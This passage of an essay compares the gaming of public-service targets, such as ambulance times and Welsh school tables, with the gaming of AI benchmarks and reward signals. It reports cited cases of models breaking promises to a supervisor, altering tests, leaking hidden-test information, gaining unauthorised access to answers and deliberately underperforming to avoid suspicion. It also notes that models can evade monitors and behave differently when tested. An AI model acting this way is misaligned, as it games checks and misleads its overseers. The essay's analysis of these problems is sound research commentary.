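But the 6 points cover only one kind of gaming. Services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in category A varied fivefold. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Moving a call out of category A leaves no spike in the response times. There were also allegations that services had stationed ambulances in towns, where they could reach most calls quickly, at the expense of rural patients. That would have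 produced accurate figures and real improvements for some patients.

The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, in some cases by starting the clock late or changing a call's category afterwards. In Wiltshire, which the inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

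Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if a government adopts only measurement systems that nobody has a reason to game, providers probably won't take those systems seriously.

The ambulance comparison supports this conclusion only in part. It compares a target that fed into a public ranking with the same target on its own, and officials in none of the countries used response times purely as intelligence. The chief executives of English services also risked losing their jobs, so the effect of public shame can't be separated from that of fear of dismissal. Much of the period fell before the target was due in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Faster ambulances were also meant to save lives. Research on cardiac arrests in Scotland had suggested that arriving within eight minutes would raise survival from 6 per cent to about 8 per cent, but Bevan and Hamblin had no figures on whether more English patients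 survived.

### Welsh schools without league tables

Wales's decision to stop publishing school league tables comes closer to a direct test of Hood's distinction. Pupils still took GCSEs, the national examinations at age 16, and local authorities still used each school's results to discuss its strengths and weaknesses. The results continued to serve as intelligence, but officials no longer published them for use in rankings.

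Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, matched 193 Welsh secondary schools with 193 similar schools in England, where league tables continued. They compared pupils who took their GCSEs in 2000 and 2001, before Wales stopped publishing league tables, with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. Average points per pupil, where one point is one GCSE grade, rose from 38.7 to 44.5 in the English schools and from 38.6 to 42.2 in the Welsh ones, so the Welsh gain was 2.2 points smaller.

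After adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores, school spending and other differences, the researchers put the loss at 1.92 points, roughly one grade lower in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five grades of C or better was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers estimated that this was about as harmful as adding eight pupils to a class of 30. The loss was greatest in schools with the poorest and lowest-scoring pupils, and there was no effect in schools in the top quarter of the league tables.

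Gaming of the C grade is unlikely to explain why English schools pulled ahead of Welsh ones. Newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good grades, so a school could climb the table by concentrating on pupils just below a C. If that explained the gap, Wales should have fallen behind mainly on this measure. But when the researchers put the measures on a common scale, Wales had fallen behind by almost the same amount on average points, which the tables didn't use for ranking. Teaching to the test remains a possible explanation because it would raise both measures, and the researchers had no data on what pupils learned beyond their examinations.

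The timing also leaves some doubt. The gap was close to zero in 2004, peaked at 3.9 points in 2006 and fell to 2.0 in 2008. In 2005, two years before Wales, England introduced new vocational qualifications that counted towards the scores, which fits this pattern rather well. Burgess and colleagues argue that these qualifications made up too small a part of most pupils' scores to explain the whole gap.

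They also examined how the tables had worked. If parents' choices had been driving schools to improve, the loss should have been larger where schools had more local competitors, but it wasn't. Burgess and colleagues suggest that public naming and shaming may have mattered more, as in Wisconsin. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013) reported the same overall finding in the journal version of *A natural experiment in school accountability*. In *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, its own account of the research, the University of Bristol credits publicity around the work with contributing to a reversal of the Welsh policy in 2011.

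### Hood's hypothesis about culture

By 2012 Hood was arguing that big claims for management by numbers are hard to assess, because there are dramatic anecdotes of both success and failure. His hypothesis about organisational culture implies that targets, rankings and intelligence each work better in some cultures than in others. A private report might be enough for a team of surgeons who care what their colleagues think of them, but useless in a hospital where nobody discusses results.

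None of the comparisons above was designed to test this. England and Wales differed in how they used numbers and perhaps also in culture, so either could explain a difference in results. The league tables offer a hint. Hood suggested that small, closely connected societies such as Wales are less inclined to rank their public services. If rankings also worked badly in such societies, Welsh schools should have lost little when the tables ended, but they appear to have lost a good deal. However, this evidence concerns national culture, and the culture of a school or hospital can differ greatly from that of its country.

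Greener (2017), in *Performance management that works?*, compares two schemes with a reputation for success, one in English local government and the other for family doctors. He emphasises that both drew on people's own motivation to do good work. Because he chose cases that others had already called successful, his comparison can suggest what the schemes had in common but can't show whether they would fail in a different culture. Testing that would require using the same number in the same way in organisations with different cultures.

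## What the distinction implies for AI objectives and metrics

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) presented Bevan and Hood's account of English hospitals to AI researchers. They list threshold effects, ratchet effects and output distortion among the ways people game a metric, and argue that AI makes the problem worse. Training a model means adjusting it to improve a chosen measure, so in deep learning the measure is a target from the start.

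*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) cites both papers to warn that a score can stop being valid when it is the only basis for a leaderboard. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a general guide to designing metrics, draws on Thomas and Uminsky. None of these works uses Hood's distinction between targets, rankings and intelligence, so applying it to AI is an inference from his definitions. Pass marks and training rewards resemble targets, and leaderboards are rankings. A test works as intelligence if developers keep it out of training and don't use its results to promote a model or choose between versions.

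### Developers and models

An AI developer is in much the same position as a hospital trust. Its staff know which benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) outsiders look at, and can work on those at the expense of other things. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), benchmark scores steer research and people's choice of models, and plausibly investment.

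A model can exploit a score without a motive like a hospital manager's, because training makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. Google once treated hours of viewing as a sign of how happy YouTube's users were. Thomas and Uminsky report that Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, believes this led the recommendation system to favour conspiracy theories, because viewers who think the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

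Output distortion can therefore affect both developers and models. The other two effects need special conditions.

Threshold effects occur only where there is a pass mark. Developers often reward a model for writing code that passes a set of automated tests, and once the code passes, the model gets no further reward for making it clearer. Developers can face thresholds too, because some have tied release decisions to a model's capability in internal tests. A developer that must add costly safeguards above a certain level of capability would have a reason to report a score just below that level.

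A ratchet effect requires a standard that rises with past results and someone who anticipates the rise. A regulator could create this effect by basing each developer's next safety standard on its last result. There is less reason to expect it in models, because training usually rewards a model for its current task, not for keeping later tasks easy.

### Proxy rewards

Many language models learn partly from human preferences. Asking people to judge every answer would take too long, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human comparisons and use its score as a proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as training raises this proxy. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could compare the proxy with the preferences it was supposed to capture.

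For models trained by reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward follows this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and d is how far training has moved the model from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 2 and β is 1, the gain peaks at about 2.7 when d is 2.7, then falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

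The proxy score keeps improving during this decline, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

A proxy reward of this kind is not quite a target in Hood's sense, because a higher score always earns more reward. It works more like the large bonus that made the invented hospital department put all its effort into speed and none into care. Developers can limit the damage by capping the KL divergence, which means deciding in advance how strongly to optimize the proxy.

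Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the cap should depend on the amount of preference data. In their analysis, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the cap. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks making the model worse. The results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large gold model, fit the formula closely. Under this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit on the gain by only about 35 per cent.

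### Models that follow the grader

Over-optimisation can happen even if a model does not know it is being scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training also makes models sensitive to what they believe about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. A model with this sensitivity would be closer to Hood's managers, whose behaviour depends on what others will do with a number.

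The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

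A late-training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The task was the same in every case, so the late version's behaviour depended heavily on the consequences it had learned to expect. This is the closest parallel in AI to the effect of a measurement regime.

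Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3, the grader's influence grew during training, while the model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. They also tested two models that had learned to alter test files when other researchers rewarded them for passing coding tests. The one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run with no safety training, so other models may differ.

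Some models have already gamed tests much as some hospital managers have gamed targets. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nove's Soviet director also deliberately underperformed, but to keep the next year's target low.

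### The Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 243 models from 42 developers, using records of two million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

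"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and then published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. English hospitals could not do this, because a hospital has only one set of results for each year.

If the 27 versions were identical and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

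Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. They did, but a developer that can choose the higher score benefits from this sort of error. Arena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of luck shrinks. It estimated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points once a model had 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. Their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the variation between versions arbitrarily, and said that any developer could test privately under a policy Arena had published in March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the central problem, that developers have a strong reason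 to game the leaderboard if they can hide all but their best score.

More votes cannot prevent output distortion. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. To test how useful such data might be, the researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with one of Meta's Llama models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent.

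On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The gains were therefore specific to Arena's kind of question, though such a small decline is weak evidence that the model got worse at anything else. Arena pointed out that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard comparisons, not human voters, so the benefit on the real leaderboard could differ.

### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The company used it partly as intelligence in Hood's sense, to track how well models could do software engineering on their own. The benchmark also served as a ranking, because developers began to report their scores whenever they launched a model.

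OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). One test, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest honest score on the benchmark's 500 problems would be about 84 per cent.

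OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce some of the original solutions or the exact wording of problems. The problems came from public code, which developers use to train their models, so this could happen without any developer aiming at the benchmark. Training on the answers can raise a model's score, whereas a hospital can't shorten its waiting times by reading last year's figures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

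A signal that developers use to monitor models for misconduct can likewise lose its value once they train against it, because the models may learn to avoid triggering the signal while continuing the misconduct.

Even a test kept out of training may not work as intelligence. Hospital staff usually know whether a bad figure will get them into trouble, but a model may be unable to distinguish a test that counts from one that doesn't. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a test and gave the answer they inferred the evaluators wanted. Such a model may behave better in the test than elsewhere, even if its developer never intended to act on the score.

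### Protecting a measure

OpenAI has responded to these problems by investing in tests that experts write privately and asking others to do the same. Manheim thinks secrecy is useful when the purpose is to measure rather than motivate, which fits Hood's idea of intelligence. He warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what is being measured. It also makes outside scrutiny harder. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that publishing metrics makes them easier to game, but argues that nobody can fully understand a system without knowing which metrics it optimises.

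Dave and colleagues tested private benchmarks in a simulated market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. Hiding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test in real markets.

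Changing a measure regularly also helps, but models can adapt far more quickly than hospitals. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy reward using judgments from a stronger expert model. Each update corrected the proxy, but when it had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimisation better.

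Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several metrics with qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected. Bevan and Hood doubted that extra indicators could eliminate distortion, and Manheim notes that testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat in all of them. Audits can find faults that extra metrics would miss, but they take a lot of work. Three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. When OpenAI audited 138 of the problems eighteen months after the release, at least six engineers reviewed each one.

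A well-protected measure may still change nothing, as with the ambulance standard that didn't count toward the star ratings. Consequences may matter even more for AI, because hospital staff who see a poor result can improve out of professional pride, whereas a held-out score has no effect on a model unless its developer retrains, restricts or withholds it. However, the evidence that consequences matter comes from public services, and developers might act on private results more readily than Scottish hospitals did.

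### Choosing which model to release

If developers act on a held-out score, it becomes a weak target. A company that trains 27 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has selected for that score without training on the test. Over several generations of models, its staff will also learn which training methods tend to produce high scores on that test and keep using them.

One reply is that weak pressure can do more good than harm. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and something irrelevant, such as luck or voters' fondness for long answers. Suppose also that the two parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points across versions. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will be about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points will reflect real quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the company still releases a better model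 than it would have by choosing at random. Arena similarly defends private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models.

Selection is also more limited than training. With 270 versions instead of 27, the best would still score only about 40 points above average. A company that selects among finished versions can choose only from what training has produced. Thousands of further training steps can create a way of exploiting the score that none of those versions had.

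Fresh data can remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But new voters may like long answers as much as the old ones did, so fresh votes can't correct a lasting difference between what the test rewards and what the developer wants.

A developer can reduce the problem further by using one set of tests to choose a version of a model and looking at a second set only afterwards. If a bad result on the second set can stop the release, staff have a pass mark to meet and will gradually learn how to meet it. The developer can slow this by withholding the detailed results from the people who train the models and by replacing the tests before the next release.
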